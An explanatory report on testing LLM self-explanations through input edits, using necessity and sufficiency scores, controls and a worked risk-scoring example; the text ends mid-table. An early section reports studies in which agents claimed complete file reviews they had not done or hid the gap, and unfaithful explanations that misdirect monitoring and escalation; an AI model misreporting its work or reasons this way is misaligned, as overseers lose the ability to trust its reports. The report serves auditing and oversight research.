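# Checking LLM Self-Explanations from Observable Behaviour, and What a Check on One Decision Can Show

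## What LLM self-explanations are and how operators use them

A self-explanation is a statement in which a large language model (LLM) gives reasons for one of its own outputs. Many companies now run LLMs inside agent workflows, which are software processes that combine one or more LLM calls with ordinary code, databases and other tools to carry out a multi-step task. A decision component is an LLM call that returns a recommendation, a judgement or the next action, and whose result later steps depend on. The operator is the person or supervising program responsible for the agent's outputs, and must decide what to do with the reasons.

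*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tests such reasons in two cases that illustrate the arrangement. In the advisor case, an LLM receives a client's profile (such as age, occupation, financial goals and investible assets) and descriptions of a pool of financial advisors. It selects the advisor who fits best and lists the three parts of the profile that most influenced the choice. In the prompt-risk case, an LLM receives a prompt that a user has sent to a chatbot and scores its risk from 1 (benign) to 5 (critical). It then lists the three risk categories that most influenced the score, such as a request for illegal advice or a jailbreak attempt (an effort to bypass the chatbot's safety rules). An explanation's cited factors are the parts of the input that it names as influences.

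Components like the risk scorer exist outside research. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two free-to-download models that judge a piece of content against a written policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* shows an output format with a violation label, the numbers of the rules that apply, a confidence level and a rationale of one or two sentences.

A decision component is also a natural unit to check, because many deployed agents have a fixed structure around it. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and found that 16 used structured workflows, in which the order of tasks is set in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The LLM has some freedom within each step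 but cannot change the order of the steps, so an operator can tell exactly where a given judgement entered the process.

### Reasons, chains of thought and reports

An agent's "explanation" can mean the reasons it gives for a decision, the chain of thought it writes before an answer, or its report of what it did. A check that works for one may be useless for another.

The reasons for a decision can take several forms, including lists of the most important words in the input and counterfactual statements, which specify a change to the input that would have led to a different answer (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*). A component may return its reasons with the decision or in reply to a later question. The OpenAI guide recommends asking the model to decide first and then justify the decision briefly. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible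 to Actionable*, point out that asking a model to explain its prediction may influence the prediction. An operator who tests a component should therefore leave the request for reasons in the prompt, since without it the component may behave slightly differently from the one in service.

A chain of thought is the text that a model generates before giving an answer. Agarwal and colleagues also count it as a form of self-explanation. Unlike a list of cited factors written after the decision, a chain of thought can affect the answer, because the model has it in context when it produces the answer. Researchers can test for this effect by cutting the chain short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the answer changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models put the chain in a reasoning channel and the label and short rationale in an output channel.

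Operators of many commercial models never see the chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company's programming interface (API) does not show the reasoning text. Anthropic returns at most a summary, and its *Migration guide* notes that Claude Opus 5 leaves out even that unless the customer asks for it.

An agent's report of what it did can be checked against the record of its actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models sets of files to review and compared each final response with the transcript of the run. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as touched if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. Agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs the response either claimed a complete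 review or did not disclose the gap. Reports can also omit most of an agent's actions without being false. In the sessions that *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined, the agents' reports referred to about one action in eleven. *MCAIR* (2026) treats a false report of completion as a mismatch between the report and the execution record, not as evidence of intentional deception. This limit is sensible because the record shows what the agent did but not why the report differs.

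Logs don't record the reasons behind a decision. A log will show that the component received a client's age and assets and returned a certain advisor, but not which of the two inputs mattered. To find out from the outside, someone has to change the input and see what happens to the output. The rest of this report is mainly about the reasons LLMs give for their decisions and how to test them.

### What operators do with the reasons

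Pawar and colleagues say the factors an LLM cites can be used to monitor a system, diagnose its errors and decide when to escalate an output. Herrewijnen and colleagues say self-explanations can help audit and debug workflows in which LLMs make the decisions, but that fully autonomous, high-stakes deployments also need stronger guarantees and monitoring. A wrong explanation causes a different problem for each of these uses.

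Monitoring means tracking, over many outputs, which factors drive them. The operator of the prompt-risk component might count how often its explanations cite each risk category and put more defensive work into the most-cited one. This helps only if the categories cited most often are also the ones that most influence the component's scores. Pawar and colleagues found that models cited jailbreak attempts most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had greater measured influence on the scores. A team that relied on these counts would have misjudged what was driving its risk scores, and might have focused its defensive work on jailbreak attempts as a result.

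To diagnose a bad output, a developer looks for the part of the input that caused it. Suppose a 62-year-old client who has returned to university lists her occupation as "student", and the advisor component matches her with a specialist in clients in their twenties. The explanation cites her financial goals and her preference for contact by text message, so the developer rewrites the instructions about financial goals. If the occupation field produced the match, the rewrite may change nothing, though the developer may believe it fixed the fault. The next mature student would then get the same poor recommendation.

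Operators use escalation to decide which outputs a person must review. In the case studies by Pan and colleagues, every team that used an LLM to judge outputs paired it with human reviewers, with experts checking low-confidence cases and a random sample of high-confidence ones. The OpenAI guide proposes using OpenAI's model for similar triage and lists the model's ability to cite specific policy rules among its advantages. But if a routing rule depends on cited factors, a wrong citation can keep a case from reaching a reviewer. For example, a rule might send a prompt to a nurse whenever the component cites a medical emergency. If a prompt contains both swearing and a question about an overdose, and the explanation cites only the swearing even though the overdose raised the risk score, the rule won't send the prompt to the nurse.

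A random sample might still include the case, but the reviewer would see nothing wrong, because the score is high, the prompt is full of swearing and the explanation mentions swearing.

### Plausibility, behavioural agreement and faithfulness

The reviewer in that example has judged the explanation by how convincing it is. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave the standard warning against this. Drawing on earlier definitions, it separated plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge gives legal weight to reasons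 that had no part in the prediction. An implausible explanation would at least have made the judge hesitate, which helps explain why Jacovi and Goldberg call this possibly the worst case.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject usefulness as a substitute. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. So if an operator's reviewers do better with explanations, this shows that the explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful.

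Distinguishing the two properties is especially important for LLMs. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the plausibility of self-explanations to training on a vast range of human text and then on human feedback, both of which favour answers that read like good human reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to information about how that process ran, so they consider the explanation unlikely to come from real introspection. It could still be correct, just as a person may correctly guess why a colleague made a decision, but its fluency is not evidence either way.

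An operator can observe whether the output responds to changes in the input as the explanation implies, but cannot observe the reasoning process directly. Suppose the advisor component's explanation cites investible assets. If the operator changes only that field and the recommendation changes, the explanation and the behaviour match on this point. Such a match is behavioural agreement, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. The component may have compared the client's assets with the range that each advisor usually handles, or it may have treated large assets as a sign of an older client and matched on age. Either process could give the same result in this test, but only the first fits a reader's likely understanding of the explanation.

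Researchers disagree about what to call the property measured by tests that edit inputs and compare outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure only self-consistency. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model may produce its answers and its explanations by different internal processes whose outputs happen to agree. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends the term "faithfulness". It argues that if changing one part of the input changes the model's output, then the output depends on that part in that context, and that this dependence is a real property of the model's reasoning.

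The two positions are closer than they sound, since both can accept that the dependence is real and that an explanation which omits it is incomplete. Neither holds that a dependence on assets shows what the model did with the figure. The term "behavioural agreement" refers only to what the test establishes. On that basis, a clear mismatch is strong evidence against an explanation, while a match rules out one way the explanation could be false.

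### Why many operators have only inputs and outputs

Checks on behaviour matter partly because many operators cannot inspect the model's internals. Seventeen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used closed-source models, which the provider runs and customers use through an API. Operators of these models have black-box access, meaning they control the inputs and see the outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) or its activations (the values it computes while processing an input). Agarwal and colleagues say researchers turned to input-output measures partly for the same reason, since the size and proprietary nature of LLMs made methods based on the model's internals nearly impossible to use. An operator who runs an open model such as gpt-oss-safeguard has the weights, but analysing them takes expertise that few operating teams are likely to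 have.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but also the minimum for an informative audit. An auditor can easily query a system many times to see how it behaves in practice. Because a black-box check uses only inputs and outputs, it does not depend on how the model works inside, and operators can run the same check on a model and its successor. This is useful when providers replace their models. Pan and colleagues report that upgrades can break a workflow, so some teams keep old models running beside the new ones.

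The most basic form is a per-decision check, which tests the explanation of one output. For the 62-year-old student, it would test whether her goals and contact preference had the influence described in the explanation. Whether behaviour alone can verify an explanation, and in what sense, is a separate question from how far a verified explanation generalises. Jacovi and Goldberg allowed that an explanation method might be trustworthy for some inputs and not for others, so a good result for this client may not carry over to a 30-year-old client with a business to sell. It may carry over even less to the agent as a whole, because the recommendation is only one of several steps and other components act on it for separate reasons.

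## Turning an explanation into claims that a test can refute

No test can refute the explanation for the 62-year-old student's recommendation, "I chose this advisor because of her financial goals", until someone says what it predicts. Suppose an operator changes her goals, leaves the rest of her profile alone and gets the same advisor back. The operator might conclude that the explanation was wrong, but a colleague could defend it by saying that the goals were enough to produce the match and that her contact preference would have produced it anyway. If the advisor had changed, the colleague would have counted that in the explanation's favour too.

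Research on the inner workings of models has had the same trouble. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that their field relied too much on intuition and asked for clear hypotheses that evidence could prove wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists what a falsifiable claim about a fault needs: a stable causal unit, predictable effects from intervening on it, and clear criteria for success or failure. The list is about a model's internal parts, but it suits a black-box check just as well. For the student, the unit is the financial-goals field, the intervention is a particular replacement value, and the criterion is whether the component returns a different advisor.

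Deciding what counts as a change takes more thought when the output is a number. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, point out that people who ask for an explanation usually have a contrast in mind. A loan applicant, for example, cares more about why her credit score is below 700 than about why it has its exact value. Pawar and colleagues count any change in the 1-to-5 risk score. An operator who sends every prompt scored 4 or 5 to a reviewer may care only whether the score drops below 4, in which case a fall from 5 to 4 would not count as a change.

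### What "because of X" can predict

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two senses in which part of an input can be "important". The part is necessary if changing it changes the output, and sufficient if the output stays the same as long as the part remains. The paper's example is a hate-speech detector that reads "I hate women". In a good detector, the word "women" should be fairly necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But it should not be sufficient, because merely mentioning women is not hateful.

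A list of factors contains further claims. If the model ranks them, the ranking means that X mattered more than Y. If the operator asked for the most influential factors, the list also implies that no uncited factor mattered more than a cited one. In the advisor case, with three cited factors and 15 uncited ones, this last claim covers 45 pairs and is false if the uncited factor had more influence in even one of them. To test either kind of comparison, the operator must first choose a measure of influence, because X may rank above Y on necessity and below it on sufficiency.

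On a looser reading, the explanation only has to mention what made a difference. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a single factor into the input, such as the word "secretly" in a sentence about Jordan staying late to finish a colleague's report. The explanation passes if it mentions the insertion when the decision changed, or leaves it out when the decision did not. This test is easy to score, but it does not check ranking, and it covers only the factor that the tester thought to insert.

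### The causal definitions

The standard definitions of necessity and sufficiency as probabilities come from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write x for the presence of a possible cause and y for the occurrence of an outcome, with x′ and y′ for their absence. A subscript marks something that an intervention sets, so y′ with the subscript x′ means "the outcome would not have occurred if the cause had been absent". The two probabilities are:

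$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y) \qquad PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that introducing the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.

Tian and Pearl show how far apart PN and PS can be with invented data about a drug. When researchers assign the drug at random, 16 in 1,000 patients die with it and 14 in 1,000 die without it. When patients choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users die and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. If half the patients choose the drug, the deaths among non-users amount to 14 per 1,000 patients overall. That already equals the death rate expected if nobody took the drug, so every user who died would have lived without it, and PN is 1. Yet PS is at most 0.031, meaning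 that the drug would kill no more than about 3% of the surviving non-users.

Tian and Pearl describe necessary causation as concerning one specific event, and sufficient causation as concerning what a type of event tends to produce. They also show that, without further assumptions, observed frequencies generally set only upper and lower limits on the probability of each, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

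Watson and colleagues define the terms differently. They start with a context, the range of inputs to measure over, and a factor, any condition on those inputs. Their PS is the share of inputs with the factor that get the output. Their PN is the share of inputs with the output that have the factor, so it is low when many other conditions lead to the same output. They compare PS to precision, the share of a classifier's alarms that are correct, and PN to recall, the share of real cases it catches. Two papers can therefore report different quantities as the "PN" of the same component.

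### Computing the scores for one decision

An operator who can query the component at will has an advantage over a drug researcher, because the same client can go through again with one field changed. Pawar and colleagues build their necessity score on this:

$$PN(f) = \frac{1}{n_f^-} \sum_{t=1}^{n_f^-} \mathbf{1}\left[M\left(x_{-f}^{(t)}\right) \neq y\right]$$

Here x is the original input, M is the component and y = M(x) is its original output. The factor under test is f, and x with the subscript −f is the input with only that factor changed. The operator submits the changed input several times. The trial number is t, and n with the superscript − is the number of trials that gave a valid response. The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. PN is therefore the share of valid trials in which changing the factor changed the output.

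The sufficiency score uses the opposite edit:

$$PS(f) = \frac{1}{n_f^+} \sum_{t=1}^{n_f^+} \mathbf{1}\left[M\left(x_{+f}^{(t)}\right) = y\right]$$

The subscript +f marks an input that keeps f at its original value and removes or masks the other changeable factors. The letter n with the superscript + is the number of valid trials on that input, and PS is the share of those trials that returned the original output. The list of advisors and the ordinary request inside a risky prompt stay in place throughout, so PS is relative to that fixed background. Pawar and colleagues run three trials per edit, so when all three are valid, a score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

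These are simple frequencies and should be read differently from Pearl's probabilities, partly because the component's output can vary by chance. Suppose the component returns advisor A on 80% of runs with the original profile, and on 50% of runs after the operator changes the client's age. If the original output was A, the age field's PN will average 0.5. Pearl's PN is the share of the runs that returned A that would have returned someone else if the age had been different and every chance event in the run had stayed the same. An operator using an API generally can't replay a run that way, but Tian and Pearl's limits for a factor that the experimenter controls put this share between (0.8 − 0.5)/0.8 and 0.5/0.8, or 0.375 and 0.625.

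Chance can also make an irrelevant field look necessary. If the operator changes a field that the component ignores, the component will still return someone other than A on 20% of runs. The field's PN will average 0.2, although Pearl's PN for it is 0. For this reason, Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating single runs as definitive evidence. Rerunning the unchanged input a few times gives the operator a baseline.

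The sufficiency score departs from Pearl's definition in a different way. Pearl's PS covers only cases where the outcome was absent before the cause occurred, but the empirical PS has no such condition. Suppose the component sends every blank profile to the same generalist, and the client's original recommendation was that generalist. Every field the component ignores would then get a PS of 1. Balkır and colleagues guard against this by measuring sufficiency as a difference from a baseline prediction. For the advisor component, one extra query with all 18 fields masked would reveal the problem.

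### When changing one factor at a time misleads

Two invented prompts each combine a harmless request with two risky passages, A and B. The harmless request alone scores 1. In the first prompt, A is a jailbreak attempt and B asks for illegal advice, and either is enough for the top score. In the second, A gives a stranger's home address and B asks how to enter a house without waking anyone. Either alone is only mildly worrying, and the top score requires both.

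| Passages left in the prompt | Score when either is enough | Score when both are required |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (the original) | 5 | 5 |
| A only | 5 | 2 |
| B only | 5 | 2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

In the either-or prompt, removing just A or just B leaves the score at 5 because the other passage is still there, so both have a PN of 0. An operator who looked only at necessity would conclude that neither passage affected the score. Keeping either one alone preserves the 5, so both have a PS of 1.

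The PN and PS values reverse when the component needs both passages. Removing either one drops the score to 2, so each has a PN of 1. Keeping only one of them also gives a 2, so each has a PS of 0. An operator who looked only at sufficiency would dismiss both.

If a prompt has only two removable passages, A and B, removing B produces the same prompt as keeping only A, so the two scores come from the same two queries. The scores give separate information only when the prompt has more than two removable passages.

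Herrewijnen and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the assumption in removal tests that each part of the input contributes independently. This is one of their reasons for thinking such tests unsuitable for LLMs. But the pattern also occurs outside LLMs. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) gives an example in formal logic in which either of two arguments is sufficient for accepting a third and neither is necessary. An operator can also drop the assumption by changing factors in groups.

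In the either-or prompt, removing both A and B lowers the score from 5 to 1. The pair has a PN of 1 although each passage alone has a PN of 0, which shows that each passage was a backup for the other. If the component instead needs both passages and the prompt also contains a third, removing only the third leaves the score at 5. The pair then has a PS of 1 although each passage alone has a PS of 0.

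Testing factors in groups also reveals a kind of incomplete explanation that single-factor scores miss. Suppose the explanation of the either-or prompt cites the jailbreak attempt but leaves out the request for illegal advice. The two passages tie on both single-factor scores, so comparing those scores doesn't reveal the omission. But if the operator removes everything the explanation cites and the score stays at 5, something uncited was enough to produce it.

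In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025) argue that a group that is only sufficient or only necessary may not reveal everything a model relies on. They search for small groups that are as close as possible to being both, with an adjustable weight on each property. In the either-or prompt, A alone would pass as sufficient, but only A and B together are both sufficient and necessary.

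Groups of fields are harder to test than single fields because there are so many of them. To check one recommendation, testing 18 client fields singly for necessity takes 18 changed inputs, or 54 calls at three trials each. Testing every pair takes another 153 inputs and 459 calls, and testing every possible group takes 262,143 inputs and nearly 800,000 calls. Bharti and colleagues note in the 2024 version of their paper that finding the best small group is NP-hard in general, which means no known method is fast in every case. A prompt with four risky passages has only 15 possible groups, so 45 calls cover them all.

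Changing random subsets of words together, as Balkır and colleagues do, reduces the number of queries needed for longer inputs because each query contributes to the scores of several words. Their method gives more weight to queries that change only a few words. An operator who wants to test an explanation, rather than discover the full set of influences, can use even fewer queries by starting with the group of factors that the explanation cites. With three trials per test, removing all three cited factors in one test and keeping only those three in another takes six calls.

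### Which claim each use depends on

A developer who wants to repair a bad output needs the necessity claim. Tian and Pearl describe troubleshooting as a case where someone sees an unwanted effect, suspects a condition, and wants to know whether changing the condition would remove the effect. If replacing "student" with the 62-year-old's former occupation produces a different advisor, the occupation field was necessary for the bad match. A PN of 0 would not rule out the field as a cause, because her free-text notes might also mention that she is starting university. That would make this an either-or case, and the developer would have to change both the field and the notes to find out.

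Sufficiency is more relevant to whether the same fault will affect other clients. If the model still names the specialist in young clients when everything except the word "student" is masked, the next mature student is at risk too. Balkır and colleagues used necessity and sufficiency scores to predict different errors in hate-speech classifiers. They expected a classifier to flag harmless mentions of a group if the group's name had high sufficiency, and to flag abuse of unprotected targets, such as cauliflower, if the name had low necessity. They report that the scores did correspond to different kinds of false alarm.

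Monitoring depends mainly on the comparative claims. A team that counts citations of each risk category does not need every cited factor to be strictly necessary or sufficient. The counts are still useful with scattered mistakes, but not with a consistent preference for one category. The team also has to choose between necessity and sufficiency scores. Necessity scores are better for estimating how risk scores would change if jailbreak attempts disappeared from incoming prompts, while sufficiency scores are better for finding which categories can produce a high risk score by themselves.

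A rule that escalates cases based on the factors an explanation cites relies on the claim that the explanation omits nothing important. Suppose that, in the prompt with swearing and a question about an overdose, either one alone would have produced the high score, and the explanation cites only the swearing. The overdose question has a PN of 0, because the score would stay high without it, so a necessity test would not detect the omission. Its PS of 1 shows its influence, but the swearing also has a PS of 1, so comparing the two would not detect the omission either. For a routing rule, it makes more sense to require that no uncited factor that should trigger a review has a high PS, whatever the PS of the cited factors.

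### Asking for a testable explanation

Free-form reasons are hard to test because someone has to work out which part of the input each phrase refers to. "Her long-term plans" might mean the financial-goals field, the retirement field or both. Before their main tests, Pawar and colleagues compared 13 ways of asking for reasons. Every format asked for three ranked factors. The formats varied the ranking markers (numbers, letters or bullets), the tone of the instruction and the response layout, and some told the model that its explanation would be evaluated. Twelve let the model name factors in its own words, while the thirteenth required it to choose from a fixed list of either the 18 client fields or the eight risk categories.

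To isolate the effect of the list, they compared the fixed-list prompt with a matched prompt that allowed free wording. They measured positional instability, the fraction of the ranking's three positions whose text changes when the model receives the same input again. With fixed names, mean instability fell from 0.929 to 0.235 in the advisor case and from 0.858 to 0.240 in the prompt-risk case. Some of this fall reflects the measure itself, which counts a change if free wording produces "investible assets" on one run and "size of her portfolio" on the next, although both refer to the same field. The results therefore show that fixed names give the operator something definite to edit, but not that the model switched reasons less often. Even with the list, nearly a quarter of positions changed between runs, so an operator should save the explanation that came with the decision and test that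 one.

A stable explanation may still be wrong. A component that cited financial goals, age and investible assets for every client, in that order, would have an instability of 0 whatever drove its recommendations. Pawar and colleagues make the same point, and use repeatability only to choose a format. They also tried four more elaborate prompts, including one that asked the model to simulate changes to the input and another that asked it to criticise and revise its answer. None of the four consistently brought the rankings closer to the measured necessity scores.

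Prompts can make explanations look better while making them less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to classify a text and then edit it minimally so that their own answer would change. This kind of explanation is easy to test by feeding the edited text back to the model and seeing whether its answer changes. When a prompt told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that human annotators had marked, but they changed the models' answers less often. The models came from the older LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families and the tasks had only two possible answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The result is still a good reason not to choose a prompt by how sensible its explanations look.

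The wording of the request also determines which claim the operator can test. Pawar and colleagues prompted the model to consider both whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether the factor alone would determine it, and then to give a single ranking. In the either-or prompt, each passage is fully sufficient but not at all necessary, so the model has no correct way to combine the two criteria. An operator who needs one specific claim could request only that, for example by asking which fields would be most likely to alter the recommendation if changed.

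With a fixed list, the model cannot name an influence that is not on it. All 18 names in the advisor case are client fields. If the component tends to choose whichever advisor comes first in the pool, or favours advisors with longer biographies, the model cannot report this. Scoring the uncited factors won't help either if the operator takes them from the same list. Adding an "other" option with a line of free text would let the model report such an influence, though someone would then have to interpret the text. The operator can also test for suspected influences directly, for instance by shuffling the order of the advisors and running the same client again.

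## Testing the named factors by changing the input

Once an explanation names its factors from a fixed list, an operator can test it by editing those parts of the input and querying the component again. The procedure that Pawar and colleagues used works for a single decision and has five steps:

1. Record the input, the decision and the cited factors in their stated order, all from the same response.
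2. Build two changed inputs for every factor present, whether or not the explanation cites it. One alters only that factor. The other keeps it and strips out the other changeable factors.
3. Send each changed input three times and discard invalid responses.
4. Calculate PN, the share of trials in which altering the factor changed the decision, and PS, the share in which keeping it alone preserved the decision.
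5. Compare the scores with the stated order, then look for an omission, meaning an uncited factor that scores higher than the lowest-scoring cited one.

Testing 18 factors for one advisor recommendation, with three trials under each of two criteria, takes 108 calls. Testing a prompt with four risky passages takes 24. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost $3.22 per 1,000 calls with reasoning switched off and $6.12 at high reasoning effort, for inputs of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments). At those rates, 108 calls cost between 35 and 66 cents. An advisor query would cost more because it includes the records of all 13 advisors. Testing only the three cited factors would take 18 calls, but it could not reveal a factor that influenced the recommendation and was left out of the explanation.

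The procedure tests one explanation, but the component might cite other factors if asked again. To account for this, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) collects explanations for the original question and its changed versions, then compares how often they cite a concept as a factor with how much changing that concept affected the answer. This approach is better for judging how a component tends to explain a given case than for checking the explanation already on file.

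### Three ways to alter a factor

A necessity score depends on what replaces the original value. Contrast substitution uses a valid value that is as different as possible from the original. Pawar and colleagues applied fixed rules to do this for client profiles. They replaced a value in an ordered list, such as an age range, with the one at the same position counted from the other end. They flipped yes-or-no fields and changed a rating of x on a 1-to-10 scale to 11 − x. For a category or a piece of free text, they used the alternative that shares the fewest words with the original.

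Blank removal takes out the information by writing "UNKNOWN" in a profile field or deleting the passage from a prompt. Similar-value substitution makes a small change, such as moving the client's age to the next range or swapping a risky passage for another of the same kind.

Pawar and colleagues relied mainly on contrast substitution for profiles, because a missing value may itself affect the recommendation. For prompts they relied on blank removal, since a risky passage can go without disturbing the rest of the text. They also compared the methods on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The mean PN of the first-cited factor was:

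| Comparison | Contrast substitution | Blank removal | Similar-value substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor, first set of clients | 0.615 | 0.531 | – |
| Advisor, second set of clients | 0.573 | – | 0.412 |
| Prompt risk | 0.706 | – | 0.311 |

Stronger edits gave higher scores, so a PN of 0.5 means little without knowing what the edit was. The ranking of the factors depended less on the type of edit. In the first set of clients, mean PN fell from the first-cited factor to the third under both contrast substitution (0.615, 0.438, 0.322) and blank removal (0.531, 0.335, 0.254).

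The pattern disappeared with similar-value substitution in the prompt-risk case. The means for the three cited factors were 0.311, 0.331 and 0.307, so swapping a passage for another of the same kind changed the risk score in almost a third of trials, regardless of the factor's rank in the explanation. Some of those changes may reflect real differences in severity between the two passages, and others might have occurred even without the swap.

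The replacement rules also need care when the test concerns one client. If one client rates retirement planning at 1 and another rates it at 5, the first rating becomes 10 but the second becomes only 6, so the second client's PN will probably be lower even if the field matters equally to both. In an ordered list with an odd number of ranges, the middle range mirrors to itself, so the "changed" profile is identical to the original. The fewest-shared-words rule can select a near-synonym, such as replacing "retire at 55" with "stop working early", because the two phrases share no words. An operator checking a single decision can avoid these problems by choosing each replacement by hand and recording it next to the score.

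### Two controls: the unchanged input and the empty one

Ordinary variation between runs can make a factor look necessary even if the component ignores it, and the risk grows with the number of factors tested. Suppose a component gives a different answer on 5% of runs even when the input is unchanged. A factor it ignores will then show at least one change in three trials 14% of the time. That is tolerable for one factor, but an advisor explanation leaves 15 uncited. If the component ignores all 15, the chance that at least one scores above zero is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. Even if the answer changes on only 1% of runs, the chance is 36%. Any such accidental score counts as an omission if a cited factor scored 0.

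Rerunning the unchanged input measures this rate. A published average can't replace that measurement because the rate varies widely between inputs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose the better of two good answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, the verdict differed from the majority in 13.6% of trials, but each model was perfectly consistent on at least eight questions and deviated more than 20% of the time on eight others. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so a clear-cut decision should be more stable. When Frohn had GPT-5.4 repeatedly mark students' mathematics explanations against a rubric, its marks had an agreement of 0.942, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Choosing among 13 advisors, several of whom may suit the client, is probably more like choosing between two good answers.

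Many operators try to remove the variation by setting the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, so at 0 the model should always pick the most probable one. But Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes the results as only mostly deterministic, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* makes the same point about LLM APIs in general. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), which used LLMs to compare the safety of different responses, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes when rerun at temperature 0.

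How much a temperature of 0 reduces variation across reruns depends on the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 11 models as essay markers and attributed 38% to 100% of the variation across reruns to raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7. But in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), the one model fixed at temperature 0 agreed with itself no more often than nine models that offered no temperature control.

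Pawar and colleagues say they queried every model at temperature 0, but some of the models do not accept that setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, that model returns an error if a request sets the temperature while reasoning is on, and Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 does the same for any non-default temperature. These restrictions cover four of the eight model configurations in the study. The shared interface the researchers used may have dropped the temperature parameter, in which case those four ran at their default temperatures.

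Rerunning the same input shows how much of an apparent effect could be ordinary variation. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5's answers agreed 85.7% of the time on pairs of equivalent questions and 93.7% of the time on identical questions. Ordinary variation could therefore account for over 6 of the 14.3 percentage points of disagreement on equivalent questions, so the change of presentation should not be blamed for all of it.

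Three reruns are too few for a good estimate. Even twenty reruns with no change in the decision are consistent with a true rate of up to about 14% (at 95% confidence). Reruns can also show that the recorded decision was unusual. If the component normally picks advisor B for this client but picked A that time, most edits will appear to change the decision, and nearly every field will look necessary.

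The other control removes every changeable factor and records the default answer. It matters for sufficiency. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, give an example from a classifier that looks for personal attacks in comments. The classifier predicts "no attack" for an empty text. An explanation that highlights nothing therefore looks almost perfectly sufficient for a "no attack" verdict, with a score of 0.971 in their example. They correct for this by rescaling. Applied to PS, with b for the share of empty-input runs that return the original decision, their correction is:

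$$PS_{adjusted} = \frac{PS - b}{1 - b}$$

Suppose a profile with all 18 fields blank produces the client's actual advisor in half of the runs, so b is 1/2. A field with a PS of 3/4 then has an adjusted score of 1/2, and a field with a PS of 1/2 drops to 0. If the blank profile always produces that advisor, b is 1 and the formula is undefined, which is appropriate because the sufficiency test cannot distinguish between the fields for that client. This problem is less likely for high-risk prompts. Removing the risky passages leaves only an ordinary request, and if the component scores that request 1, it has not reproduced an original score of 5.

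Pawar and colleagues report neither control. They did resend identical inputs when choosing a prompt format, but they give figures only for changes in the explanation, not in the decision. Their similar-value test may include some accidental reruns, since a yes-or-no field has no nearby value and so stays unchanged, but they do not report those trials separately. They cannot release the exact test cases, so outsiders can't run the controls on the same data.

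### A worked example

An invented prompt contains an ordinary request and four risky passages, and the component scores it 5. The explanation cites the jailbreak attempt, the harmful request and the personal data, in that order, but not the request for illegal advice. The operator deletes one passage at a time and sends each shortened prompt three times.

| Deleted passage | Stated rank | Scores in the three trials | PN |
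|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempt | 1 | 5, 5, 4 | 1/3 |
| Harmful request | 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 1 |
| Personal data | 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 0 |
| Request for illegal advice | Uncited | 4, 5, 4 | 2/3 |

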